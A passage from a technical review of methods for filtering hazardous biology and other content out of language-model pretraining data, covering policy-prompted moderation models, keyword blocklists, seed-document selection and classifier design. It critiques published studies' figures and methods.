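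Palla and colleagues argue that the older pipeline had some protection against such effects, because individual misreadings could average out across thousands of labels. Prompting a model uses no such set of labels, so it lacks this protection. They suggest recording every change to the prompt, as programmers do with code, since even a formatting change can alter decisions.

Longer policies help if the extra text contains new information. Palla and colleagues found that accuracy rose on average as they added facts and examples, although the effect varied by category. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, models that saw only the category descriptions flagged far more Bluesky posts than human annotators did, and adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number flagged. With the full policy, the best model reached an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts, compared with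 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Bluesky's system scored lower because it caught only 12% of the unsafe posts, although every post it flagged was unsafe. Annotators judged only about 27 of the 1,000 posts unsafe, so the exact scores are uncertain.

The same study tried replacing the instructions with past decisions as examples. The best version did almost as well, with an F1 of 0.59, but took about three times as long and cost three times as much with the largest models. *Case as Judge* (2026) uses no language model for the final decision. It finds stored cases that resemble a new post and classifies the post by a vote among their labels, so a platform changes its policy by relabelling the stored cases.

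### Following a policy that changes or defies common sense

A model can score well without following the policy closely if the policy matches what it would already label harmful. This failure shows up only when the policy changes, which tests have rarely covered. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that developers typically train and test image safety classifiers under a single fixed policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes a score for cases where a different policy reverses the correct decision on the same image.

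Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a simple version of this test on text. They took conversations that violated one or more rules in a policy, deleted only those rules, so that the correct answer became "safe", and asked the model again. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its answer to "safe" in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to follow user-written policies, did so in 36%.

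The policy had some effect, since the models labeled almost everything safe without one. They seem to have responded to the presence of rules without relying enough on their content. Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. These were small models, so larger ones may well do better, and Li, Zhao and Xiao were introducing a competitor to them.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy. The first version had about 16 rules that a model could check independently. The second added exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that waives another in an emergency. The third had a similar structure but used invented concepts, so ordinary ideas about safety were little help. The model had to list exactly the rules that a conversation broke.

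| Exact matches | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

For the last row, the researchers asked about each rule separately and supplied its relevant exceptions. This removed most of the loss from exceptions, which suggests that the smaller model could apply a rule but couldn't work out which of nearly 30 rules affected one another. Unfamiliar concepts remained difficult.

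When the rules were independent, models often matched a keyword without checking the context, for instance by treating a claim that the chatbot had reported or denied as one it endorsed. When the rules had exceptions, models often applied an exception on the basis of one phrase and missed other text showing that it didn't apply. Similarly, a model using a hazard rubric that exempts "general educational content" could wrongly exempt a detailed protocol because it begins with a paragraph of textbook biology.

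These scores overstate the problem for a filter, which needs one decision per document rather than a complete list of broken rules. Language models also wrote the conversations and policies, though experts who checked a sample agreed with over 90% of the labels.

Better training may help. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on policies that contradict one another, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising a single boundary. They report that it was at least as accurate as much larger models in seven areas of harm. The lead authors work for Zentropi, which makes the model.

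### What carries over to pretraining filters

Moderation systems mostly judge short texts. Markov and colleagues' training examples averaged 722 characters, while a research paper can have tens of thousands. Palla and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models perform worse as their input gets longer, even well below the maximum length. Accuracy on posts therefore probably overstates accuracy on long documents.

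Users also help platforms find mistakes by complaining when their posts disappear. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) includes appeals among the things that moderation needs besides a policy in a prompt. Even platforms that get this feedback miss a lot. Annotators reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled but that closely resembled ones it had labelled, and judged about 35% to be unsafe. A developer filtering a training corpus gets no complaints, because people never find out that their web pages were removed, and so has to look deliberately for errors in both the removed and the kept text.

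A platform can also correct its policy after launch. OpenAI often releases a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The developer of a data filter would have to retrain the model to make such a change, so the speed of the GPT-4 loop helps them only while they are drafting the labelling guide.

Moderation systems often have to respond within a fraction of a second. A data filter can take longer, but it may have far more text to process. One of the open-weight models in the Bluesky study processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. At that rate, 100 million documents would take almost four years on the same hardware, even if they were as short as posts. For biology, OpenAI reduces the computation needed by first running small, high-recall classifiers to find text on the subject, then having Safety Reasoner review only that text. O'Brien and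 colleagues' filter similarly applies a blocklist first and then a classifier.

Markov and colleagues' methods for rare categories apply more directly, because hazardous documents are also rare. Li, Zhao and Xiao's deletion test is also easy to adapt. A developer can take documents that a model grader has marked hazardous, delete the rubric item each one matched, and run the grader again. If it still marks a document hazardous when no remaining item applies, associations with danger that the model already had are probably overriding the written definition.

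## Building a keyword blocklist

A blocklist replaces the labelling guide with a list of words. Applying it takes only a text search, so most of the work is choosing words that appear often in hazardous documents and rarely in harmless ones.

### A word list from a search engine

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a large collection of web text for training language models and an early example of how filtering with a word list can go wrong. To exclude offensive language, its creators dropped every document that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined the removed text and found that the list had disproportionately excluded text from and about minorities.

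According to Dodge and colleagues, the list was originally made to keep words such as "porn" and "sex" out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Using it to filter C4 removes whole documents, so a false positive that would have hidden one suggestion from a user can instead delete a page of sexual health advice.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested the same list on web pages from August 2024, this time flagging single sentences. They identified the people named in each sentence and looked up their gender and origin. The list removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. For people the study classed as post-colonial, including African Americans, it removed 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. A second list, of hate speech terms, removed less than 1% for every group. Both lists are supposed to catch toxic language,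 so the choice of list can matter more than the definition behind it.

### Extracting terms from hazardous papers

O'Brien and colleagues built their biology blocklist from examples of the text they wanted to remove. They used Llama 3.3 70B for the first two of these steps:

1. The model read 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget collection and listed the specialised terms in each. The prompt asked for terms that would be rare outside scientific literature, such as the names of organisms, diseases, compounds and methods. It excluded everyday English, words common to many sciences, and general terms that COVID-19 had made common, such as "pandemic" and "coronavirus".
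2. The model then judged each term by itself and kept it if it related to any item on a list of biorisk categories, which the paper redacts.
3. A ratio test dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers.
4. The remaining 6,178 terms became the blocklist, and the filter flags any document that contains two or more of them.

The paper is inconsistent about some of these details. Its main text gives the number of source papers as 24,453, but that is the size of the whole forget collection. One sentence also gives the threshold as "more than two" terms.

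The first prompt has the model list terms that identify a paper's subject and distinguish it from other scientific fields. It doesn't mention danger, so a standard laboratory enzyme qualifies as readily as a dangerous virus. The model assesses danger only in the second step, without the context in which the paper used the term.

### An ambiguous ratio

The third step could have corrected for this, but the paper's description of it is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues define the ratio as the percentage of forget papers that contain a term, divided by the number of general biology papers that contain it. Dividing a percentage by a count makes little sense, because the result depends on how many papers each collection holds. They tested several minimum ratios on validation data and chose 0.4. They conclude that forget papers account for at least 40% of each remaining term's occurrences, but the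 ratio as defined doesn't measure a share of the total.

The difference is large. For a term that appears in 100 of the 15,231 forget papers, the table shows how many harmless papers could also contain the term before the test dropped it. The table treats all 59,041 harmless source documents in the training data as general biology papers, which most of them are.

| Meaning of 0.4 | Most harmless papers allowed | Forget papers' share |
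|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers containing the term | 150 | 40% |
| Number of forget papers ÷ number of harmless papers | 250 | 29% |
| Percentage of forget papers ÷ percentage of harmless papers | about 970 | 9% |

Under the first reading, a term stays on the list only if it is at least about 2.6 times as common in forget papers as in harmless ones, whereas under the last it can stay even if it is 2.5 times as common in the harmless papers. Anyone reusing the method should check which version the released code applies.

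### What the error figures measure

O'Brien and colleagues tested the finished list on two sets of documents.

| Test documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers and rewritten versions of them | 58% | 98% |
| The same, plus web documents | 44% | 98% |

The web documents in the second row came from a sample that the blocklist had already flagged, so the row doesn't measure the list's performance on web text. Every harmless web document counted as a false positive, and the hazardous ones could only raise recall. The test set contained 1,027 hazardous and 6,637 harmless web documents. Adding these to the first row as flagged documents reproduces the second row almost exactly, so the fall in precision depends only on how many web documents of each kind the researchers added.

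The test set held only part of the full sample of about 75,000 flagged web documents. Llama's labels for the full sample are a better guide. Llama labelled only about 11% of these documents hazardous, even with a prompt that favoured that label. If its labels are roughly right, nearly nine out of ten web documents that the list flags are harmless.

The recall figure also covers a narrower range of text than it appears to. The test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms, so the two sets share much of their vocabulary. To add variety, the researchers had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams. But the prompts for articles and lectures required the model to keep all technical terminology, which is what the blocklist searches for. A list that finds 98% of these documents could still miss a forum post that explains the same method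 in everyday words.

The blocklist's recall on web text is unknown because nobody labelled a sample of the web documents it let through. O'Brien and colleagues say they didn't measure errors on the real training data because labelling enough of it would be very difficult. They infer high recall from the filtered models' close-to-chance scores on WMDP, but that inference holds only for the knowledge WMDP tests.

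On the full corpus, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. For both main filtered models, the researchers removed every flagged pretraining document without a second check.

### How the list drifted from its instructions

The paper prints a random sample of 100 terms from the list, some of which depart from the extraction prompt's instructions. "Coronaviruses" is in the sample although the prompt gave "coronavirus" as an example of a word to leave out. "Bioinformatics" names an entire field and appears in papers across biology and medicine. "Microcephaly", a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small, was probably included because the Zika virus can cause it, so a model classifying the word alone could label it "related" to a dangerous pathogen.

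At least ten of the 100 sampled terms are ordinary laboratory supplies or methods, including Taq DNA polymerase (an enzyme that copies DNA) and a commercial kit for extracting DNA from blood. If the sample is typical, the full list has several hundred such terms. The ratio test kept these terms, which suggests it may have been loose, although virology papers also mention them often.

Two terms are enough to flag a document, so a few broad terms can flag many documents. A course description that mentions bioinformatics training and coronaviruses would match. A travel notice would also match if it warned pregnant women about microcephaly and gave the scientific name of the Asian tiger mosquito, *Aedes albopictus*, which is also in the sample. The oil-price article from the Omicron wave, mentioned earlier, must have matched at least two terms, because the classifier that removed it processed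 only documents the list had flagged.

Other terms match too few documents. The sample includes "haemophagocytic lymphohistocytosis", a misspelling of an immune disorder (the second word should be "lymphohistiocytosis"). An exact search for it finds only documents with the same mistake. The British spelling "in situ hybridisation" would miss papers that use the American spelling unless the list also contains "in situ hybridization".

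These errors are easy to find because a biologist could read all 6,178 terms in a few days, which would be impossible with the 35 million documents that the list flagged. Nothing in the sample suggests that anyone read through the terms before the researchers ran the filter.

### Changing the matching rule

A rule that counts matches is harder on long documents. Suppose that harmless text contains a listed term by chance once in every 5,000 words, and that these matches are independent. In a 500-word article, the expected number of matches is 0.1, and the probability of at least two is

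1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. In a 20,000-word report, the expected number is 4, and the probability rises to 91%. The report is no more hazardous than the article but is almost certain to be flagged.

Chen and colleagues avoided this by compiling a list of harmful CBRN named entities, meaning the names of specific things that call for extra caution, and scoring each document by how densely they occurred. A long textbook that mentions a nerve agent twice gets a low score. But a hazardous page inside that textbook gets a low score too, because the harmless pages lower the density.

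The blocklist required the fewest resources of their methods. They left it out of their F1 comparison because they designed it to catch only some kinds of harm. Removing everything that either the blocklist or their main classifier flagged didn't consistently improve the results. They suggest that the classifier was already finding most documents that contained the listed names.

A blocklist can also require certain combinations of words. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wanted to know whether models behave worse after training on text about badly behaved AI, so they needed a corpus with almost no text about AI and wrote a blocklist by hand. Some of its terms flag a document on their own, including the names of AI companies, fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". Other terms flag a document only when it contains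 both one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from another group, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals".

The pairs add a little context, but the two words can appear anywhere in the document and need not refer to each other. The list would flag a report on a football match between robots if it mentioned the goals. It did flag a news story that covered a public meeting on military AI and described a robot that finds land mines.

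Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. Since they built the list to meet this target, catching all 230 examples is weak evidence of its recall on new documents. They chose high recall because missed documents would have spoiled the experiment, and they say the method is probably unsuitable for training production models.

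### When the data already has labels

A rule can follow its definition much more closely if the data has reliable labels. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered a database of protein sequences, which is used to train models on strings of amino acids instead of prose. Each entry identifies the organism it came from, so a rule can remove all viral proteins by looking up each organism in a taxonomy. That rule removed 0.88% of the entries. A narrower rule, covering only virus families that infect humans, removed 0.11%.

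To define the "viral pathogens of concern" they used for testing, the researchers compared the human-infecting viruses with official lists of controlled pathogens, then had to correct the results by hand. They added nine entries from those lists that had no automatic match in the taxonomy and removed one false match. They also added three hantaviruses that cause disease in people, because the database they used listed no human host for them.

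Even with accurate labels, Maiwald and colleagues had to decide which proteins to remove. A model might learn about viral proteins from similar ones in other organisms, so they tried a wider filter that also removed close relatives of viral proteins. It removed 4.77% of the entries, and more than four-fifths of those were not viral. This is over-filtering if the definition covers only viral proteins, but not if it covers anything that helps a model predict them.

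### What a list cannot represent

Web pages rarely have labels like these, so a text filter has to infer the hazard from the words. A blocklist only checks whether certain strings appear. It would flag the sentence "Our laboratory has never worked with filoviruses or coronaviruses", which contains two terms from the published sample, because the search doesn't take "never" into account. A description of a vaccine trial can produce the same matches as a plan to misuse the same virus.

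Names also change. In 2022 the World Health Organization adopted "mpox" as the new name for monkeypox, so a list containing only the old name misses documents that use the new one. Writers can also avoid technical names, for instance by writing "the enzyme that joins pieces of DNA" instead of "T4 DNA ligase". Some hazardous documents may contain no unusual terms if the danger lies in the order of ordinary steps.

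Adding more terms to the blocklist catches some of the hazardous documents it misses, but also flags more harmless text. Requiring three matches instead of two flags less harmless text but misses more hazardous documents. With either change, the filter still only counts matching terms, so it can't separate documents by what they say about a subject.

Developers still use blocklists because they take little compute and can work surprisingly well. When O'Brien and colleagues used the list alone in both training stages, accuracy on the harder-to-guess WMDP questions fell from 43.0% to 35.4%. The average score on four general benchmarks fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%, although MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell by 1.7 points.

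A blocklist can also reduce the number of documents a slower tool has to check. Running the classifier on only the flagged pretraining documents would take about 0.2% of the computation used to train the model. Running it on all pretraining documents would take about 2.6%, by a rough calculation that assumes documents of similar length. The saving matters much more if the slower tool is a large model grader. The list's low precision then does less damage, since the slower tool can restore harmless documents. Its recall matters more, because hazardous documents that the list misses never reach the slower tool.

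Blocklists are also easy to diagnose, because a developer can record which terms flagged each document and rank them by how much text they remove. Tice and colleagues did this and found that ordinary technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most frequent triggers. A developer can then delete a broad term and rerun the list on labelled documents to measure the lost recall.

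## Choosing the seed documents

Unlike a blocklist, a classifier can weigh all the words in a document together. It learns from seed documents labelled hazardous (the positives) or harmless (the negatives), not from the hazard definition itself, so it may rely on any difference between the two groups, including differences unrelated to danger.

### How the negatives set the boundary

Suppose a hazard definition covers "steps for growing a dangerous virus", and a developer collects 100 laboratory protocols for growing such viruses as positives. If the negatives are all recipes and repair guides, which give steps but don't mention viruses, a classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by flagging everything that mentions a virus. If the negatives are all news stories about outbreaks, which mention viruses but don't give steps, it can do the same by flagging everything that gives steps.

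| New document | Negatives were recipes | Negatives were outbreak news | Under the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol for growing a dangerous virus | Removed | Removed | Remove |
| Textbook passage on how viruses infect cells | Removed | Kept | Keep |
| Protocol for growing yeast | Kept | Removed | Keep |

Both classifiers have the same positives and make no mistakes on their own seeds, so their mistakes appear only on new documents. If the developer uses recipes and outbreak news together, neither shortcut works and the classifier has to identify documents with both features.

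A hard negative is a harmless document that closely resembles the hazardous ones. For this definition, a good example would be a paper that studies the same virus but doesn't give the steps for growing it. Random web pages are mostly easy negatives. Few of them mention viruses, so a classifier trained with only these as negatives will probably learn to recognise the subject rather than the hazardous content.

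### The WMDP papers as seeds

O'Brien and colleagues built their classifier's training set around WMDP's two biology collections, using the 24,453 forget papers as positives and the 66,360 retain papers as negatives. Both collections come from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

The positives only loosely match any definition of hazard, because nobody graded the forget papers for danger. Many may contain one relevant fact among pages of ordinary virology, but the classifier receives a single label for the whole paper.

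Li and colleagues used keywords to exclude the questions' topics from the retain papers. This kept most hazardous papers out of the harmless group without anyone having to read 66,360 papers, but it also removed many of the best hard negatives. For example, a harmless paper on viral vectors for gene therapy and a history of bioweapons treaties both match excluded topics. Li and colleagues didn't publish their exclusion list, so other researchers can't tell how many such papers it removed.

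Li and colleagues saw a similar problem in their unlearning experiments, which also erased harmless knowledge of virology. The first version of their method used Wikipedia text as the material to retain, because text closer to the forget papers partly retaught the model what it was supposed to lose. They explained that such general text was too imprecise a guide to what to remove and what to keep, and they recommended that others try the biology collection. Unlearning and classification are different tasks, but both need harmless examples that show where the hazard ends.

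Judging by how Li and colleagues chose the WMDP papers, a classifier could probably separate the hazardous ones from the harmless ones by vocabulary alone. If the harmless group contains few papers on reverse genetics or enhanced pathogens, the names of those topics are enough to identify most of the hazardous group. The blocklist's results are some evidence against this, because only 58% of the papers and rewritten papers it flagged were hazardous. But the blocklist gives every term equal weight and includes many general laboratory terms, whereas a classifier can learn which words matter most. A simple test would be to train a word-count model on the same papers. If it did nearly as well as a neural classifier, a classifier would not need to learn anything beyond vocabulary to separate the seeds.

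Some documents that the finished classifier removed are consistent with this inference. In a small random sample of removed papers, O'Brien and colleagues found a review of whether microbes contribute to Crohn's disease and a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients. A sampled web page described how immune cells attack transplanted lungs and didn't discuss a pathogen. These texts share much of their vocabulary with papers on dangerous viruses. The classifier's very low threshold may also explain their removal, so this sample doesn't show whether the inference is correct.

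Positives can also fail to cover the knowledge that a developer wants to remove. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, checked how much of WMDP the forget collections cover. For each question, it searched the corresponding collection for the longer words in the correct answer. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches were also accidental. Of five cybersecurity matches that the researchers inspected, only one involved related knowledge. In another, "special" in an answer about passwords matched "specially" in a text about the memory of Android phones.

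From these five cases, *SHRED* estimates that the collection teaches about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five cases are far too few to support a percentage, but a developer who used this collection as positives for a cybersecurity filter should still expect large gaps. The biology collection looks much better, although 92.9% is an upper limit because the researchers didn't inspect those matches.

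### Adding other kinds of text

Almost all the WMDP documents are scientific papers, while a pretraining corpus also contains lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues expected that a classifier trained only on papers might perform poorly on the other formats, so they made three additions.

They had a Llama model rewrite every hazardous paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and did the same for a sample of the harmless papers. (One appendix names the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the rewriting model, and another names the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.) They added negatives from other fields, using WMDP's cybersecurity collection and related collections on economics, law, physics and chemistry. Finally, they added the 75,000 or so web documents that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. The training portion of the data had this composition:

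| Training documents | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewritten documents | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web documents | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

The researchers set aside another 60,667 documents for validation and testing. The full dataset includes 20,119 hazardous and 74,016 harmless original documents, counts that don't match the sizes of the WMDP collections. The extra harmless documents may be from other fields. The paper doesn't explain why about 4,300 forget papers are missing.

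The paper estimates that rewriting papers and labelling web documents to prepare these seeds took about two-thirds of the computation for the filter, while training the classifier took about 2%.

The rewritten papers make up about two-thirds of the hazardous examples. They add more variety in format than in wording, since most keep the papers' technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote every hazardous paper but only some of the harmless ones, so 71% of the rewritten documents are hazardous, compared with 21% of the originals. A classifier could therefore learn to treat the style of the rewrites as a sign of hazardous content. For example, the lecture prompt asked for rhetorical questions, marked key points and implied slide changes, so an ordinary biology lecture with these features could score too high.

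This too is an inference. The classifier also saw 18,575 harmless rewrites, which should weaken any such effect. The paper's test set wouldn't reveal the problem clearly, because 58% of its rewritten documents are hazardous too, so a classifier that used the shortcut would often be right. Comparing the scores of harmless papers before and after rewriting would be a more direct check. Rewriting the same proportion of hazardous and harmless documents would avoid the problem.

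The documents from other fields are easy negatives for a biology filter. They may stop the classifier from flagging technical writing in general, but it can't learn from them which biology is harmless. "Harmless" here also means only that a document poses no biological threat, so the classifier learned to keep cybersecurity documents that contain detailed attack techniques. A developer with a wider hazard definition would have to change these labels before reusing them.

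The web documents are probably the most useful addition. Each had matched at least two blocklist terms, so the 53,051 that Llama labelled harmless are hard negatives from the kind of text the classifier would later judge. Their labels are less reliable than an expert's would be. O'Brien and colleagues tuned Llama's prompt to do well on their validation documents, so any mismatch between WMDP and a developer's definition could pass into the web labels. The prompt also told Llama to label borderline text hazardous, so the most useful hard negatives may have been labelled as positives.

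Even with all three additions, the classifier saw little hazardous text in everyday language, because the web documents all contained technical terms too.

### Generating seeds from the definition

A developer can also have a language model write the seeds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, does this for classifiers that block dangerous requests to a chatbot and dangerous answers from it. It starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted and permitted categories. For chemical weapons, the restricted categories include buying restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. Permitted ones include high-school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household chemicals.

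1. A model with no training to refuse requests writes queries that cover the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each query.
3. Another model finds and removes any refusals among the results.
4. Automated steps translate the examples, paraphrase them or apply known jailbreak techniques. These change the form of a text but keep its meaning, so the label stays the same.
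5. The researchers add attacks that a model has generated, along with large pools of ordinary harmless text.

Writing two kinds of answer to the same query is an easy way to produce hard negatives, because the answers share a subject and differ mainly in what they reveal. *Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that listing the permitted categories is essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. If the developer changes the definition, they can generate new seeds instead of paying annotators to relabel old ones.

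The main risk is that the generated examples cover only part of the hazard the author meant. Suppose a constitution restricts "acquiring restricted chemicals", and the model writes 500 examples about buying from a supplier under a false name but none about theft. The classifier then learns to recognise supplier fraud. An expert who checks the examples one by one will find nothing wrong, because each one fits the category. To find what is missing, the expert has to list the cases the category should cover before reading the examples.

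The model's answers also determine how much detail the classifier treats as harmful. If the harmful answers are all numbered instructions and the harmless ones are all general explanations, the classifier may learn to recognise instructions rather than hazardous content. A model that lacks the hazardous knowledge may write harmful answers that sound dangerous but contain little usable information. If the model has that knowledge, it will produce hazardous text that the developer must store securely.

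Anthropic tested a prototype of the system with 183 active participants who tried to break it. None of their 113 reported jailbreaks drew sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic had set thresholds that favoured blocking, so the seeds may not have been the main cause. Still, permitted categories and pools of harmless text did not prevent a very high rate of false positives.

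A developer would need to change synthetic seeds written for a chatbot before using them for pretraining data, because a corpus consists mostly of documents rather than questions and answers. The same applies to the harmful examples that Chen and colleagues made by having a language model answer WMDP questions. Synthetic examples also improved Markov and colleagues' moderation classifier far less than real user text did. Language models have improved a lot since that 2022 experiment, so synthetic text might do better now, but only a test on real documents can show this.

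### Evidence that seeds move the boundary

The best controlled evidence comes from quality filters, which select good training text instead of removing dangerous text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which produced the web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues trained on, compared several fastText classifiers that differed only in their positive examples. All of them used the same random sample of web pages as negatives. For each classifier, the researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the top-scoring 10% of documents and averaged the model's scores on a core set of tests.

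| Positives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instruction examples and popular explanations from Reddit | 41.0 |
| Mixture of Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages | 34.7 |

The best and worst choices of positives differed by 6.3 points. With the best positives, keeping 20% of the documents instead of 10% lowered the score by 2.3 points. In this experiment, the choice of seeds mattered more than doubling the amount of text kept. The researchers couldn't study variation between training runs in much depth, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The scores also don't directly show which documents moved across the boundary.

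*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) examined what the winning classifier had learned and found that the words it weighted most heavily in favour of quality included "Why", "Answer:", "assistant." and "Question:". These words reflect the format of the instruction examples at least as much as their quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same kinds of seeds and examined its most extreme scores. The classifier gave a page about a company's $50,000 donation to a COVID-19 fund a 0% chance of being high quality. The researchers suspect it had learned to treat the format of news articles as a sign of low quality. A hazard classifier could learn the format of rewritten lectures in the same way.

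Even a different sample from the same source can matter. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers redrew the training examples for a French quality classifier and trained a new language model on the text it selected. This changed the language model's results more than retraining it from a different random starting point did. A developer who trains a hazard classifier only once can't tell how much its boundary depends on the particular sample. Training it several times on different samples and comparing the removed documents would give an estimate, and would take little compute compared with training the main model.

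A misplaced boundary matters more if the developer also trains the model against the removed text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of a corpus, then used the highest-scoring ones in regular training steps that made the model worse at predicting them. For the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed about 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as with filtering alone. Performance on biology, the closest subject the model was meant to retain, was also somewhat worse than with filtering alone. If a harmless document gets a high score by mistake, this method can train the model to predict it badly.

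### A procedure for choosing seeds

The developer can begin by listing the forms in which the corpus might contain the hazardous knowledge, such as papers, theses, patents, manuals, lecture notes, exam questions and forum posts. Each form needs both hazardous and harmless examples, in similar proportions, so that the form doesn't predict the label. A table like the one for O'Brien and colleagues' data makes imbalances easy to see. Other languages also need both kinds of example in similar proportions, since a classifier trained only on English can't be expected to work on them.

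Next, an early version of the classifier can help find hard negatives. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes training a first classifier to find high-quality code, then adding as negatives the samples that it selected but a separate quality filter scored poorly. Code that had high quality scores but lacked comments was also added. The paper describes these hard negatives as crucial because without them the classifier could overfit the positives and give nearly everything a high score. For a hazard filter, experts would read the highest-scoring documents and add as negatives those that are harmless under the labelling guide, such as vaccine news, biosafety manuals and the Crohn's disease review.

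Experts should check these labels carefully, because a hazardous document wrongly added as a hard negative teaches the classifier to keep others like it. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a faster loop for a quality filter, which trains each new classifier on the documents the previous one accepted and rejected. In a hazard filter, that loop could repeat the same mistake in every round. If the classifier wrongly flags immunology papers, the next version trains on them as positives and flags them more confidently.

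The developer should divide the data by source before training. O'Brien and colleagues kept all versions of a paper in the same part of the data, so that the classifier couldn't train on a lecture and then face the original paper in the test. Suppose instead that a developer assigns each document at random, with 80% going to training, and every paper has four versions. The chance that a test document has at least one other version in the training data is

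1 − 0.2³ ≈ 0.99

or 99%. The test would then mostly measure whether the classifier recognises papers it has already seen. Holding out an entire form is a harder test. For example, a developer could train on papers and lectures and test on exams, to see whether the classifier copes with a format it has never met.

Finally, experts should label a sample of the real corpus that isn't used in training. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that two of its three Arabic quality classifiers had high accuracy on a sample of web text but an F1 of 0, because they correctly identified none of the high-quality documents. In a hazard filter, the hazardous documents are the rarer class. If one document in 1,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one. The experts therefore need a random sample to see how often the classifier wrongly flags ordinary text, and a separate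 sample from places where hazardous documents are more common to see what it misses. They should also record the form of each document. If most of the errors are in forum posts, the developer can collect more seeds from forums and retrain the classifier.

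## Training the classifier and choosing the unit it judges

Training a classifier means adjusting a formula until hazardous seed documents get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. Simple formulas add up evidence from separate words, while larger ones can use the context around each word. The developer must also choose whether to score whole documents, sections or single tokens, which affects how much harmless text the filter removes along with the hazardous text.

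### Scoring a document by its words

fastText represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each document as the average of its words' vectors. *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking* (2019), for instance, used vectors of 50 numbers. A linear model then multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight and adds up the results.

*Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) shows that making the vectors longer than the number of classes can't improve accuracy. A hazard filter has two classes, and only the difference between their totals affects the score. Training therefore gives each word what amounts to a single number, positive if the word suggests a hazard and negative if it suggests the opposite. The result is like a blocklist in which every word counts for or against removal. If *a* is the average of these numbers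 across a document, then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

Harmless text can hide a hazardous passage, as it can with Chen and colleagues' density score. Suppose a hazardous 200-word passage averages 2 and so scores 0.88. If it appears in a 2,000-word article whose other words average −2, the article averages −1.6 and scores 0.17.

An average also ignores word order. fastText partly makes up for this by treating pairs of neighbouring words as extra words, so "computer virus" and "influenza virus" can have opposite effects on the score. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), which introduced fastText, reports that this works about as well as methods that model word order explicitly. But fastText can't connect words further apart. A mention of software ten words before "virus" lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the two are related.

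### Reading words in context

An encoder is a language model that gives each token in a passage a vector that depends on the text before and after it. The word "virus" gets one vector in a paper on influenza and another in an article on computer security. O'Brien and colleagues took an encoder called ModernBERT-large, added a final layer to separate hazardous from harmless text, and fine-tuned the whole model in one pass through their 198,184 training documents. Two older encoders, BERT and SciBERT, did worse. The researchers think this is because ModernBERT can process more text at once, up to 8,192 tokens.

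A developer can also leave the encoder unchanged and train only a linear model, called a linear probe, on its vectors. A probe has far fewer numbers to adjust, so it is less likely to learn accidental patterns in noisy labels. Rathi and Radford chose probes for this reason.

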